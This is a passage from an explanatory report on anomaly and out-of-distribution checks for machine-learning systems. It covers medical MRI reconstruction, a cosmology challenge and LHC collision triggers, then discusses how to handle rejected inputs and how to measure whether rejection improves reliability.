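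The second test was closer to hospital practice. The normal data were brain MRI scans of adults with glioma, a type of tumour. The overall AUROC was 0.846, but the check's success varied widely across the anomalies in the table.

| How the scans differed from the training data | AUROC | Normal scans rejected when catching 95% of these |
|---|---|---|
| Abdomen or lower spine | 1.00 | 0% |
| Blurring from movement | 1.00 | 0% |
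| CT scan of the head | 0.99 | 4% |
| Children with brain tumours | 0.81 | 72% |
| Healthy adults | 0.63 | 84% |
| Lower resolution | 0.62 | 90% |
| Patients in sub-Saharan Africa | 0.60 | 85% |
| Stroke patients | 0.59 | 83% |

The check was best at finding scans that a technician would probably notice anyway. To catch 95% of all anomalies, it had to reject 68% of normal scans. If 1 scan in 1,000 were an anomaly, only about one in 700 rejected scans would be an anomaly. The evaluation also counts rejecting an African patient's scan as a success, without measuring whether the classifier would have misread it.

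The FAIR Universe challenge, a public cosmology competition, evaluates entries only at low false-alarm rates. *FAIR Universe Weak Lensing ML Uncertainty Challenge* (Dai, Chang and colleagues, 2026) supplies simulated maps of the matter in the universe, which astronomers infer from slight distortions in the shapes of distant galaxies. Some of the test maps come from simulations with different physical assumptions, and participants must give each map an anomaly score without having seen any examples of these anomalous maps. An entry's result is the share of anomalous maps it catches, averaged over 100 false-alarm rates between 0.1% and 5%, with more weight on the lowest rates than in an ordinary average.

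Random guessing gets 0.013. The organisers' autoencoder, which compresses each map of about 250,000 pixels to eight numbers and uses reconstruction error as its anomaly score, got 0.131. A standard statistic that measures how clumpy matter is at different scales got 0.214. These are baselines for participants to beat, and the autoencoder was simple, but it still missed most of the anomalies.

### Anomaly triggers at the Large Hadron Collider

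At the LHC, the check keeps anomalies instead of rejecting them. The CMS experiment's trigger selects which collisions to record. According to *Evaluation of Novel Fast Machine Learning Algorithms for Knowledge-Distillation-Based Anomaly Detection* (2025), its first stage has to reduce 40 million events a second to 100,000, deciding on each within 3.8 microseconds, and any event it drops is lost. Most trigger algorithms look for patterns that physicists expect, so CMS added two that look for unusual events.

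AXOL1TL is a variational autoencoder that works on particles and jets the trigger has already identified. CICADA uses a small network trained to predict the anomaly score of a larger autoencoder, which works on raw energy measurements. Both learn from collisions recorded at random. Vami reports that the two systems selected more than four billion events in 2024. Events that only they selected made up less than 1% of the first stage's output, which is under 1,000 events a second, or fewer than 1 in 40,000 collisions. The threshold therefore depends on how much data the experiment can keep.

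Almost all of these events are probably ordinary physics, but physicists don't need each one to be an anomaly. *The Dark Machines Anomaly Score Challenge* (Aarrestad, van Beekveld and colleagues, 2021) proposed counting the events above a threshold and comparing the total with the number that known physics predicts. If known physics predicts 10,000 events, the count should vary by about 100. A count of 10,500 would then be five standard deviations too high, which is the usual requirement for a discovery, even though only about 5% of the selected events were new. A hospital can't use this method because it must decide about each scan separately.

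CMS similarly searched its 2016–2018 data by keeping the 1% most anomalous events and looking for an excess at a particular mass. It found no excess above three standard deviations with any of its five detection methods. In simulations, all five were more sensitive than a search without an anomaly score, but less sensitive than one designed for the particular signal.

*Machine learning for trigger, reconstruction and generation* (Giacalone, 2026) reports that the fifth version of AXOL1TL, the CMS anomaly trigger, switched in 2025 from a latent score, computed from the encoder's output, to reconstruction error. At the same event rate, the new version caught a larger share of events for most of the hypothetical signals that CMS tested. It also gained a new feature extractor, so the change of score may not explain all of the improvement. ATLAS, another LHC experiment, now has its own anomaly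 trigger, GELATO, whose first stage was running at one event a second against a target of 500.

### What happens to a rejected input

The simplest response to a rejection is to abstain, as the star study did when it dropped 5% of its stars. This suits work where no single input is essential.

A clinic usually cannot drop a patient whose scan is rejected, and Lotfi and colleagues suggest flagging unfamiliar scans for review. There may be too many to review. If the check in the base-rate example handled 100,000 inputs a day and each review took two minutes, reviewing its 5,085 rejections would take about 170 hours, a day's work for 21 people, and would find 90 anomalies. That is worthwhile if missing one anomaly is worse than doing 57 reviews. But Hennhöfer and colleagues warn that frequent false alarms wear out the people who receive them and erode their trust.

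A rejected reconstruction can also be replaced with one from a simpler method that does not depend on the same training data. A system that stores images as latent codes can save a rejected image as an ordinary file, which takes more space but loses nothing. An MRI scanner could collect the measurements it had skipped, if the check runs while the patient is still there.

### Measuring whether rejection helped

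Suppose a system reconstructs 1,000 images, and comparison with the originals shows that 40 are unfaithful. The check rejects 100 images, including 20 of the 40. Of the 900 released, 20 are unfaithful, so the share of unfaithful images falls from 4% to 2.2%. Rejecting 100 images at random would leave it at about 4%, and a perfect check would reduce it to zero, so this check achieves 44% of the possible improvement. In the crystal study described earlier, the density scores achieved at most 37% by a similar measure.

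Checks should be compared at several thresholds, because at a single threshold a stricter check can release fewer bad reconstructions simply by releasing very little. Plotting the share of released reconstructions that are unfaithful against the share of inputs released shows how much rejecting more inputs helps. A comparison of whole systems should also include the errors of the person or simpler method that handles the rejected inputs.

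The measure of faithfulness must be independent of the score. If the check rejects inputs with high reconstruction error, the average error of the accepted inputs falls automatically, even if the decoder still removes nodules from X-rays. A radiologist could compare originals with reconstructions without knowing their scores. For fast MRI, this comparison requires full scans from some patients.

The radiologist also has to examine reconstructions that the check released, because reviewing only the rejected ones reveals false alarms but not the unfaithful reconstructions that passed. If a random sample of 200 released reconstructions contains no unfaithful ones, the hospital can be 95% confident that fewer than 1.5% of released reconstructions are unfaithful. Showing with the same confidence that the share is below 0.1% would take a random sample of about 3,000 with no unfaithful reconstructions.
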